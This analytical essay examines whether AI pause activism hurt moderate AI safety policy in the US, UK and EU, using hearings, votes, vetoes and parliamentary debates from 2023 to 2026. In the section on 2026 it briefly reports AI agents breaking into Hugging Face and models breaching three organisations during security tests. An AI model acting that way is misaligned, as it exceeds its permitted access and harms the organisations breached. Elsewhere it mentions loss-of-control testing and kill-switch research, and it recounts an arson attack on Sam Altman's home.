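Aides' opinions of the governance groups matter mainly because they affect what their bosses do. Hearings, invitations, votes and vetoes leave dated records, so we can look at what happened to moderate policy after radicals did something conspicuous. If activism damages the groups' credibility, we would expect officials to stop inviting people connected with the radicals, and lawmakers to drop or weaken bills they had been considering.

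Looking at what followed a radical intervention is a crude way to judge its effect, because other events in the same months may also have influenced policy. It works best for testing the strongest version of the charge against pause activism, that one radical demand makes every safety proposal look extreme. If that were true, a rush of safety proposals shouldn't follow the demand.

### From laughter to an executive order

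On 30 March 2023, eight days after the date on the pause letter, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the signatories wanted. He then quoted Yudkowsky's prediction in TIME that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. The American Presidency Project's transcript records laughter several times. Jean-Pierre thanked Doocy for the drama, and the next reporter introduced a question about an American detained in Russia as "a little more serious topic".

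Extinction rhetoric and a maximal demand plainly met with ridicule, though some of the laughter was at Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre remarked on, and much of it presumably came from reporters. Her answer on the substance was routine. She said the administration had seen the letter, took the matter very seriously and had a "comprehensive process" under way, which she traced to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. Fox News then asked the National Security Council for comment and had received none more than 24 hours later, according to its article *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

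The Senate called signers of the pause letter as witnesses a few months later, which suggests that week had not discredited the field. In July, Senator Richard Blumenthal held a hearing on how to regulate AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) lists three witnesses: Bengio, Amodei and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. The Press Herald reported that Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter.

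On 8 September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. Its first part proposed that an independent body license AI developers (Inside Privacy, 2023). The rest covered legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. Licensing is a strong measure by Washington's standards, but it had respectable support. CSET, the Georgetown University think tank, noted that its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

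The Senate also held private forums on AI that autumn. Max Tegmark, president of the institute that had published the pause letter, submitted five policy recommendations to the forum on innovation in his *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). A forum on 6 December covered long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Near the start of his remarks there, published as *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), majority leader Chuck Schumer said that everyone in the room remembered the pause letter. He treated it as one sign of a public concern that the Senate ought to consider, and asked for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms".

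Senator Schumer's office lists the guests in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, who later fought SB 1047, and Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI. MIRI should have been the first organisation to suffer guilt by association, since Yudkowsky co-founded it and the press secretary had faced questions about his essay on live television.

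In the *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), Bourgon told senators that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving the problem of controlling it. He wanted an international coalition whose members would neither build such systems nor allow anyone else to until scientists agreed that it was safe, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky had demanded something close to this in TIME.

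The presentation was very different, though. Bourgon said nothing about airstrikes, and he listed smaller steps that Congress could take first:

- require companies to test models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new AI Safety Institute
- clarify who is liable when an AI system causes damage
- set up a registry of advanced AI chips, recording where they are and who owns them
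- give the Commerce Department more money to stop chip smuggling

An aide could start work on any of these immediately. His invitation supports Wasil's view that vagueness bothers officials more than radicalism does, but it doesn't show that any senator agreed with him.

President Biden issued his executive order in between, on 30 October, and Levin admired its reporting rule. Within nine months of the letter and the essay, governance groups had a bipartisan licensing framework, a seat at several Senate forums and the first binding federal rules on advanced models. That is very hard to reconcile with the claim that the radicals had stopped Washington from considering moderate proposals.

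The radicals did not necessarily create this opening. Jean-Pierre's "comprehensive process" and public excitement about chatbots both predated the letter. Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, give deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed's account of what worried Biden. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of recording. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which added to his worries. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had also discussed safeguards with officials that year. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, report that Biden told his staff they couldn't move at "a normal government pace", so he may have needed no encouragement from an open letter.

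People at the time drew opposite conclusions about the letter's effect. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), published six months after the letter, judged that it had failed to stop anything but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told the same reporter that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had hurt their cause. He meant their credibility with AI developers, whose cooperation he thought they would need. He may well have been right about developers, but senators can hold hearings without developers' cooperation.

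Congress passed nothing in 2023, which does fit the charge against the activists. Blumenthal had hoped for a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but a year after the announcement, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted. But most bills die in Congress, including many that nobody has called extreme. To blame the activists, we would need some evidence that they made senators who liked licensing in September less supportive of it.

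### SB 1047 and the word "doomer"

California's SB 1047 is a better test of the label, because opponents used the label against a fairly modest bill in a close fight. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill early in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to reduce the risk of catastrophes such as cyberattacks or biological attacks, and could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Wiener replied to investors who objected by saying the leading labs had already promised the White House to take safety measures.

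Opponents attacked the people behind the bill as well as its contents. Fortune (2024) reported in July that when someone posted a list of EA-linked organisations that supported the bill, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote "EA just doing EA things". A headline in the libertarian magazine Reason called the bill doomsday-driven. Wiener complained that some opponents regularly dismissed its supporters as doomers with science-fiction fears.

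Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* gives the fullest version of this attack. It blames "doomers" with EA money for almost all the early policy work on AI and names three organisations: the Center for AI Policy, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, it describes as the intellectual force behind the bill. All three do policy work or research, so an opponent in 2024 could attack "doomers" without pointing to protesters.

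The same essay says that legislators turned to these groups for guidance because nobody else had shown up. If so, the groups had plenty of influence a year after the TIME essay and lost some of it when the industry arrived with its own experts. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* similarly reports that many legislators and regulators changed their minds within six months of the bill's introduction. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had each gathered signatures from more than a hundred startups for a letter opposing the bill, and two California Democrats in Congress, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, had also opposed it. Competition from well-funded lobbyists would reduce a think tank's influence even if its reputation were undamaged.

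The bill's sponsors evidently thought that talk of extinction hurt its chances. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm told KQED that nobody had to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill, since hackers and hostile states could do enough harm with AI. But Calvin's organisation had published the extinction statement, so it would have had to answer questions about such scenarios even if PauseAI had never existed.

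California's legislature weakened SB 1047 and then passed it. Lawmakers had heard for months that the bill was the work of doomers, but a majority in each house still voted for it. The label failed to sway the people who heard it most, unless it contributed to the amendments that weakened the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to regulating models according to their cost and the computing power behind them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on a large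 model's most basic functions. Newsom did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe in any of these objections, and the first, taken literally, is an argument for a broader law.

Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he didn't give publicly. OpenAI suggested that companies would leave the state, which Wiener called a "tired argument". Fortune (2024) reported in August that eight members of Congress had asked for a veto and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that backed the bill, described Andreessen Horowitz's campaign against it as the loudest but perhaps not the most politically influential. It also repeated a rumour, which it called conspiratorial, that the real issue was who would take over Pelosi's seat.

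The two sides disagreed about whether the bill was popular. Supporters had polls in their favour, while Casado spoke of "massive public outcry" against it, according to Semafor. The veto has so many explanations that the doomer label could have been decisive or irrelevant.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The field's reputation had hardly had time to recover, so if Newsom had vetoed the first bill because of its supporters' image, he had much the same reason to veto this one. The obvious difference is that SB 53 is less demanding. Its passage is what Levin's ratchet would predict, and it weakly suggests that the first bill's content mattered more than its supporters' image. The comparison isn't clean, because Newsom had also had another year to get used to the idea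 and the political climate had changed.

The veto also shows how easily a timeline can mislead. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from the senator's office, called it a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. Some supporters drew a more combative lesson. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, the policy writer Dean Ball worried that these supporters, having failed to pass what they saw as a light-touch bill, would now join unions, tech ethics activists and opponents of technology in general to push for much heavier rules. People often turn to radical methods because moderate ones have just failed, so anyone who later finds a lot of activism alongside a lot of failed bills could easily conclude that the activism caused the failures.

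### The 99–1 vote

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large federal bill. The ban would have threatened bills like SB 53. By then PauseAI had existed for two years, critics still often cited Yudkowsky's essay as an example of what doomers want, and the White House was openly hostile to AI safety. If senators saw state safety laws as a doomer cause, at least some of them would be expected to vote to keep the ban.

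The lopsided vote is weaker evidence than it appears. Few senators were voting on catastrophic risk, since populists on the right had led the opposition. The margin may also overstate how many senators opposed the ban. Leicht argues in another essay that the technology industry's allies in the administration normally win on subjects that few voters notice. Once the ban became prominent, they expected to lose and gave up early. After that, a senator who privately liked the ban had little reason to defend it.

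Stopping a measure is also easier than passing one, as Leicht points out about the same coalition. People worried about children, jobs, copyright or states' rights could all vote to remove the ban without agreeing on a law to replace it. The vote therefore shows that safety advocates hadn't discredited a cause they shared with more powerful groups, but it is little guide to how a bill recognisably theirs would have fared.

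Leicht's later essay offers an explanation for why David Sacks attacks safety advocates in particular, when people who worry about jobs are more hostile to technology. Leicht says there are no effective altruists among Republican politicians and no "AI safety senators". He thinks powerful Republicans would turn on Sacks if he spoke with the same contempt about jobs or children's mental health. In his view, the safety movement has also made real mistakes, and old Silicon Valley quarrels play a part, but its weakness makes it a convenient target. This explanation is in tension with his advice against building a movement, since a bloc of voters is what protects the other groups from Sacks.

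### The data-centre moratorium

In February 2026 Senator Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer. The next month he and Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill to stop the construction of data centres. This is a rare case of a visible link between radicals and a radical bill, though Sanders had many other reasons to dislike data centres and the companies that build them.

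Leicht took Warner's and Fetterman's immediate attacks on the bill as a sign that it had no moderate allies. Hawley, who had written the licensing framework with Blumenthal, expressed sympathy with the concerns of the bill's sponsors.

If the bill also damaged moderate policy, we would expect its critics to have rejected audits or reporting rules, or at least become more suspicious of them. The early reactions don't show this. Warner and Fetterman attacked the moratorium itself, and the charge that it would put China first can be made against any AI bill. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China in the race to lead AI, and JD Vance saying that it would entrench the existing technology companies. Both were talking about regulation in general.

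Days after the moratorium bill appeared, Leicht, who had no wish to flatter the activists, wrote that the first part of his own programme, including transparency and reporting rules, was "going pretty well". He also felt much better about independent audits than he had a year earlier. During that year there was a hunger strike, the lockdown at OpenAI and what was then the largest pause march in London. His remarks came too soon to reflect any harm from the bill, but they suggest that three years of pause activism had not stopped the moderate proposals it was supposed to endanger.

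Activists claim much more than that. Holly Elmore writes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that when she started PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible and that existential risk was too "weird" for a mass movement. Three years later, she says, the idea is "zooming through the Overton window". A Senate bill is fair evidence that someone in mainstream politics will now openly support a pause. But Elmore has an interest in crediting her own side, and the bill's sponsors were two of the most left-wing members of Congress. The window has widened if a moderate can back a pause without embarrassment, but in March 2026 Warner evidently thought he would gain more by attacking the idea.

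### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, at the head office of OpenAI, which he had allegedly tried to break into. He was reportedly carrying a manifesto that named other people who run AI companies and said where they lived. He had written online about existential risk from AI earlier that year. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people over a shooting at the house, and then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with Moreno-Gama.

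Moreno-Gama had a known but weak link to organised activism. Transformer reports that he posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. The messages are evidence that he was interested in the group, but not that it encouraged or knew of any plan. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

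An attempted arson by someone who shares the field's central fear is about the worst case for guilt by association. If officials don't distinguish activists from governance groups, some of them should have criticized the governance groups that week. Transformer's account of the aftermath quotes no official or company doing so. The sharpest criticism is the article's own suggestion that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community raising the alarm before it had given frightened people any political outlet. That criticism applies to the whole field, including researchers who have never joined a protest.

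The article's comparison with climate change counts against the idea that extinction rhetoric makes violence likely. Climate campaigners have warned far more people of catastrophe for decades, without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. On this view, organised protest gives angry people an alternative to violence. Both claims are hard to test, because such attacks are so rare that one more or one fewer would change the conclusion.

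People in the AI world condemned the attack, but many members of the public cheered it on Reddit and Instagram, some under their real names. These commenters seemed to see it as a blow against a billionaire and showed little interest in theories of AI risk. The cheering would not have impressed politicians, but it makes the attack harder to blame on a small group of doomers.

Transformer also quotes a former Biden official who had told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil". The remark is about effective altruists and doesn't mention violence or a pause. Politico had already reported similar hostility in 2023. A governance group that lost a meeting in May 2026 could therefore have lost it because of the petrol bomb or because of this older reputation.

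### The summer and autumn of 2026

From July, events moved too fast for a simple before-and-after comparison. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Both companies reported the intrusions themselves.

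The companies and their staff also began asking for things activists had already asked for. Employees called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 9 September OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside the labs, an agreement among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

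Amodei wanted to control the speed of development, which is different from PauseAI's treaty, and his company was still training new models. But a lawmaker who wanted to dismiss any slowdown as a doomer's idea now had to call the heads of the two best-known labs doomers too.

By mid-September President Trump had declared that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and at the end of the month he promised never to "stifle" the industry. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

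The president rejects the brakes and accepts the audits, which fits the pattern a positive radical flank effect would produce. But it would be a mistake to credit activists, because the most prominent demand for brakes that month came from Amodei, and the break-ins had given everyone a reason to want auditors. A critic of activism could equally argue that the audits would have been compulsory without the label.

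State lawmakers went further than the White House. New York had already adopted the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In October, New York's city council heard testimony about AI risk from the labs and people who had recently left them. The spread of such laws is evidence against the idea that politicians now avoid safety policy. But New York adopted its law before the summer's incidents, and Californian legislators had already shown they were willing to regulate in 2024, when the pause movement was tiny.

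We can't isolate the effect of activism in autumn 2026 because other things changed at the same time. Suppose 30 senators would have voted for compulsory audits in June and 45 in October. Between those months, AI agents broke into companies, the labs asked for rules, and activists became much louder. We could observe the total gain of 15 votes, but not activism's effect on it.

| Gain that the break-ins and the companies' appeals would have produced alone | Observed gain | Effect of activism |
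|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 senators won |
| 15 | 15 | None |
| 20 | 15 | 5 senators lost |

The voting record is consistent with both the first row, which Elmore could believe, and the last, which Levin could believe. Nobody can observe the left-hand column, because the Senate that heard about the break-ins also heard from activists, and there is no other Senate to compare it with.

The causes are also hard to separate. The incidents prompted some of the activism, such as the rush to join PauseAI UK in September. Some company employees may have spoken up because protesters had made it easier, or because they had seen worrying test results that no protester knew about. When Altman and Amodei endorse a slower pace, they lend respectability to a demand that activists made first, but they also give Sacks grounds to call it a ploy by big companies. Whether their endorsement helps a think tank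 with an official probably depends on whether that official already considers the demand respectable or a ploy.

Comparing offices would be more informative than another comparison between months. PauseAI's volunteers visit only some congressional offices, while every office sees the same headlines. If the group chose which offices to visit at random, a think tank could later request a meeting with every office and compare acceptance rates. A lower rate among the visited offices would be direct evidence of harm. At present, volunteers mostly meet their own representatives, and a district with enough worried people to form a delegation is likely to have an unusual representative already.

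## What followed in Westminster and Brussels

The pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay and the extinction statement reached London and Brussels in the same weeks as Washington. If such statements discredit moderate policy wherever officials read them, British and European leaders should have backed away from AI safety too. Britain is easier to check, because ministers have to explain themselves to Parliament, whose official record, Hansard, publishes what they say.

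### Sunak's change of tone

The UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, the same day Yudkowsky's essay appeared and a week after the date on the pause letter, so neither can have influenced it much. The white paper, a statement of planned policy, left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, called it a "common-sense, outcomes-oriented approach" in her foreword. It mentioned existential risk briefly. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) was encouraged that a new central function would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risk.

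Britain's light-touch approach to AI regulation predates the pause campaign. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, finds that by 2022 the government had avoided regulating the technology itself and was already telling existing regulators to regulate lightly and focus on how AI was used.

Sunak began to sound more worried within two months. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement came out six days later. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward (2023) still found the government "keenly light touch" and reluctant to create a new regulator. In June, Sunak announced an international summit and put Ian Hogarth in charge of the AI taskforce. On 26 October he quoted the extinction statement in a speech, added that he didn't want to be alarmist, and announced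 an AI Safety Institute. The summit took place at Bletchley Park a week later.

Seven months after the radicals' most prominent interventions, Prime Minister Sunak was quoting warnings of extinction and paying scientists to test AI models. In its response to the white paper consultation, the UK government said it had been the first to publish a formal assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The strongest version of the credibility charge fails here, as it did in Washington. But protesters deserve little of the credit, because the company heads had access to Sunak before the extinction statement appeared, when hardly anyone was protesting.

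The policy on binding rules hardly changed. In the October speech, Sunak also said Britain would not rush to regulate, which had been the white paper's position in March. Extinction rhetoric may have affected what the government studied and talked about, but in November companies were free to ignore the institute's advice.

### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025 the new Labour government's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said the new name reflected its focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. The institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle presented the change as a way to support economic growth and announced a partnership with Anthropic at the same time.

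Several lawmakers disliked the renaming of the institute. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, told the House of Commons that ministers had moved the institute away from algorithmic bias, discrimination and human rights, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, thought the new name undermined both safety and security. Lord Clement-Jones, also a Liberal Democrat, called the renaming inexplicable in the House of Lords a month later.

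Kyle kept the research that doomers care about most and dropped the work on bias. A government trying to distance itself from doomers would presumably have cut that research first, so it seems less likely that ministers removed "safety" from the institute's name because they agreed with Roel Dobbe that the word had become tainted. A year later Lord Leong, speaking for the government, said the institute was testing models for autonomous self-replication and deception (Parallel Parliament, 2026). It was also distributing £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control.

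The timing suggests that the renaming was aimed at Washington. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit, where JD Vance told delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by hand-wringing about safety. That June, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. British ministers who wanted to work with Washington had good reason to prefer the word "security", whatever they thought of British protesters.

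### From Google DeepMind's door to Parliament

In the summer of 2025, PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing Google of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its testing on time. Leading AI companies had agreed to publish information about how they test their models when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before.

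PauseAI then took the complaint to lawmakers. PauseAI UK (2026) told a parliamentary committee that more than 60 British politicians had signed a cross-party letter it coordinated about the commitments. Their willingness to sign weeks after the protest suggests that it had not made PauseAI too controversial to work with. However, the letter was easy to support because it only asked a company to do what it had already promised.

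PauseAI UK also says it helped organise a Commons debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, and the transcript supports this. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, thanked two people from PauseAI for their help and urged every MP to read the group's briefing. Although PauseAI wants a global halt and Mohamed warned at length of human extinction, he asked the minister for an AI bill with cross-party support and perhaps a new select committee, which are moderate requests that a governance group would make.

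Nobody who spoke after him objected to PauseAI's involvement, though a few speakers distanced themselves somewhat from the campaigners. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery and said one didn't have to be "a catastrophist or conspiracy theorist" to be worried. Adam said the question was not whether to halt AI's progress but how to make it safe. Both then argued for regulation.

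Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, made the sharpest criticism. He thought it naive at best to expect hostile states to obey international rules on AI. He was objecting to a treaty, and his objection would apply equally if diplomats had proposed one without any protesters. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, listed existing laws that apply to AI and declined to predict new ones.

### Peers who rejected a moratorium

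Seven weeks later the House of Lords debated the radical demand itself, an international moratorium on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for one and thanked ControlAI for its support. He pointed out that Demis Hassabis had just said he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined.

At least four moderates in this debate responded to a proposed moratorium by suggesting something milder (transcript in Parallel Parliament, 2026), whereas Leicht had found none in Congress who did so.

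| Peer | Objection to a moratorium | Preferred alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Baroness Neville-Jones, Conservative | Highly desirable, but impossible in the short term with Trump in the White House | Researchers tell the government what they are doing; companies using AI report on it and submit to audit |
| Lord Tarassenko, crossbencher | Unenforceable | An ethics commission, and a consultation on forcing companies to open their models for testing |
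| Lord Patel, crossbencher | Moratoriums don't work | Measured regulation in cooperation with other countries |
| Lord Markham, Conservative | A one-sided halt would help North Korea or al-Qaeda get there first | Heavy spending on checking models, and research on kill switches to share with the world |

This is what a positive radical flank effect would look like. The debate's title proposed a halt, and speakers who disliked that idea proposed audits and compulsory testing instead. But this doesn't show that the call for a halt prompted those proposals. Peers choose whether to speak, so the debate attracted those already interested in AI, and Baroness Harding had raised the idea of Tarassenko's commission earlier that week. Members of the Lords also don't face voters. Still, the debate contradicts the prediction that a maximal demand leaves no room for anything milder, and at least four other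 speakers supported the moratorium or a ban.

The government didn't take up either version. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI and that she couldn't speculate about legislation. She ended by arguing that Britain's resilience depended on being competitive.

### Has anyone blamed the activists?

In six parliamentary exchanges on AI between December 2025 and July 2026, no speaker gave activism as a reason for caution. Instead, Leong wanted to avoid stifling innovation and doubted that one bill could cover everything, Neville-Jones blamed Washington, and others worried about enforcement. In the July exchange, which appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister preferred separate rules for each sector because AI has varied uses.

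The closest thing to a complaint about doomers was a remark by Leong on 8 January. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned that AI systems might one day evade human control. Leong said the warning "was not regarding panic or science fiction scenarios" and called it a matter of responsibility. He evidently thought the subject could be mistaken for science fiction, but he didn't say who had given it that reputation.

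Speakers on the other side were a little defensive too. Hunt said he was no Luddite. In the January debate on loss of control, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Goldsmith said that nobody could dismiss the experts as Luddites or technophobes, and Baroness Browning said much the same about her own side of the argument. They seem to have expected to be accused of opposing technology, an accusation that campaigners for a halt may well have encouraged. But Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, supported the experts' credibility by citing the extinction statement and the pause letter itself, then nearly three years old, and he named Musk and Wozniak among the letter's signatories.

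Six exchanges are only some of what ministers have said since 2023, and a minister answering a peer who has just thanked ControlAI is unlikely to call ControlAI the problem. Matt Clifford's warning about apocalyptic hype shows that advisers can have such concerns, though he was criticizing the rhetoric. Like former Senate staff, people who have left the department could probably speak more freely.

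### The missing bill

Labour promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto. This was more than a year after the TIME essay and the extinction statement, so neither had deterred the party. Once in office, it published neither a bill nor a consultation on one. When an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, Narayan replied that the government doesn't speculate about legislation in future sessions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July, ministers were promising a "regulation for growth" bill.

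Ministers put off the AI bill even though they accepted the risk from advanced AI. Narayan wrote in December 2025 that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the House of Lords Library, both Labour and the previous Conservative government had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI and supported work to reduce it. If the bill had been delayed because activism damaged the credibility of AI safety, one would expect ministers to have dismissed the risk.

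After the break-in at Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September 2026 to ask whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), also raised a credibility problem unrelated to protest. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

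Three days later the government's *Artificial intelligence update* listed no frontier AI bill. On 8 September Alex Sobel presented his own (UK Parliament, 2026) under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. According to Pinsent Masons, ControlAI's draft would make developing superintelligence punishable by prison and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel appealed to sovereignty as much as to survival, telling MPs that "we need to take back control", a slogan borrowed from the Brexit campaign.

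The government refused to support the ban but said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Sobel had already proposed one such measure with ControlAI's help. It would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, and more than ten MPs from different parties supported it (ControlAI, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). Less than a week after Sobel's speech, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Sobel didn't prompt the committee's report, since it had been taking evidence long before, but his much more extreme bill didn't stop its members from calling for regulation.

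### Brussels and the AI Act

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when the pause letter appeared. The European Commission's proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. It contained little about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and later became the basis of chatbots.

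The Future of Life Institute had been lobbying to change that since 2021. By the spring of 2023 it had two roles in Brussels. It was the organiser of the pause letter, and it was also an ordinary policy group that commented on draft articles and ran a website explaining the Act. It also favoured international agreements on AI. If pause activism quickly discredited the policy work associated with it, the institute's work on the Act should have suffered.

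The clearest reaction to the pause letter came within a month, in April 2023, when a dozen members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, published a reply. They called some of the letter's statements alarmist but shared some of its concerns, agreed that very powerful AI needed significant political attention, and asked von der Leyen and Biden to hold a summit. They also promised to add rules for powerful general-purpose models to the Act, and Parliament's version that June included some. The legislators with the most influence over the Act thus thought the letter was exaggerated but still used it to argue for a moderate law. They might have added the rules without the letter, because ChatGPT had made the lack of such rules obvious.

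Commission President Ursula von der Leyen went further than the MEPs. In her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, she quoted the extinction statement in full, praised the AI Act and proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change. She evidently didn't think that mentioning extinction would discredit her own moderate law.

The fight over general-purpose models peaked two months later, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead, arguing that the risks lay in how people use AI. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which were building such models, had lobbied against strict rules, while the Future of Life Institute lobbied to keep them in the law. In December, negotiators reached a deal that requires every developer of a general-purpose model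 to document it. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. PauseAI used the same figure as one of its thresholds for a halt. Legislators evidently found the figure credible, though they used it to require testing and reporting rather than to impose the ban activists wanted.

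This evidence is not enough to test whether pause activism damaged the credibility of AI safety policy in Brussels. The MEPs' letter is good evidence about the pause letter, but those MEPs already wanted to regulate. The decisive negotiations took place in private, and the three governments' public argument about innovation may not have been their only one. These episodes also provide no evidence about street protest, because the people involved were reacting to letters, lobbyists and companies. To find out, someone would have to ask the officials who opposed the rules whether the pause campaign had made them more suspicious of groups such as the Future of Life Institute.

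### The objection from digital-rights groups

Some of the strongest European criticism of extinction rhetoric comes from people who want more regulation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but argue that talk of superintelligence gets far too much attention and money while existing AI does harm that governments could deal with now.

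The first of Loi and colleagues' three arguments is about determinism. If everyone assumes that superintelligence is coming, they argue, the debate turns to how to control it, and nobody asks whether citizens want it. This criticism fits company heads better than pause activists, who deny that superintelligence has to come. Loi and colleagues list Yudkowsky's TIME essay as a pessimistic example of determinism, although he wrote it to argue that governments could stop the technology.

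The second argument, from Loi and colleagues, is that some longtermist calculations are falsely precise. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, sometimes multiply the chance of preventing extinction by the number of people who might ever live. To take invented figures, suppose that number is a trillion and a policy cuts the risk by one in a million. The policy then saves a million lives on average, which beats a rule that would certainly save 100,000 people today. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, the policy saves only 1,000 lives on average, and the rule is better. Nobody can measure which reduction is right.

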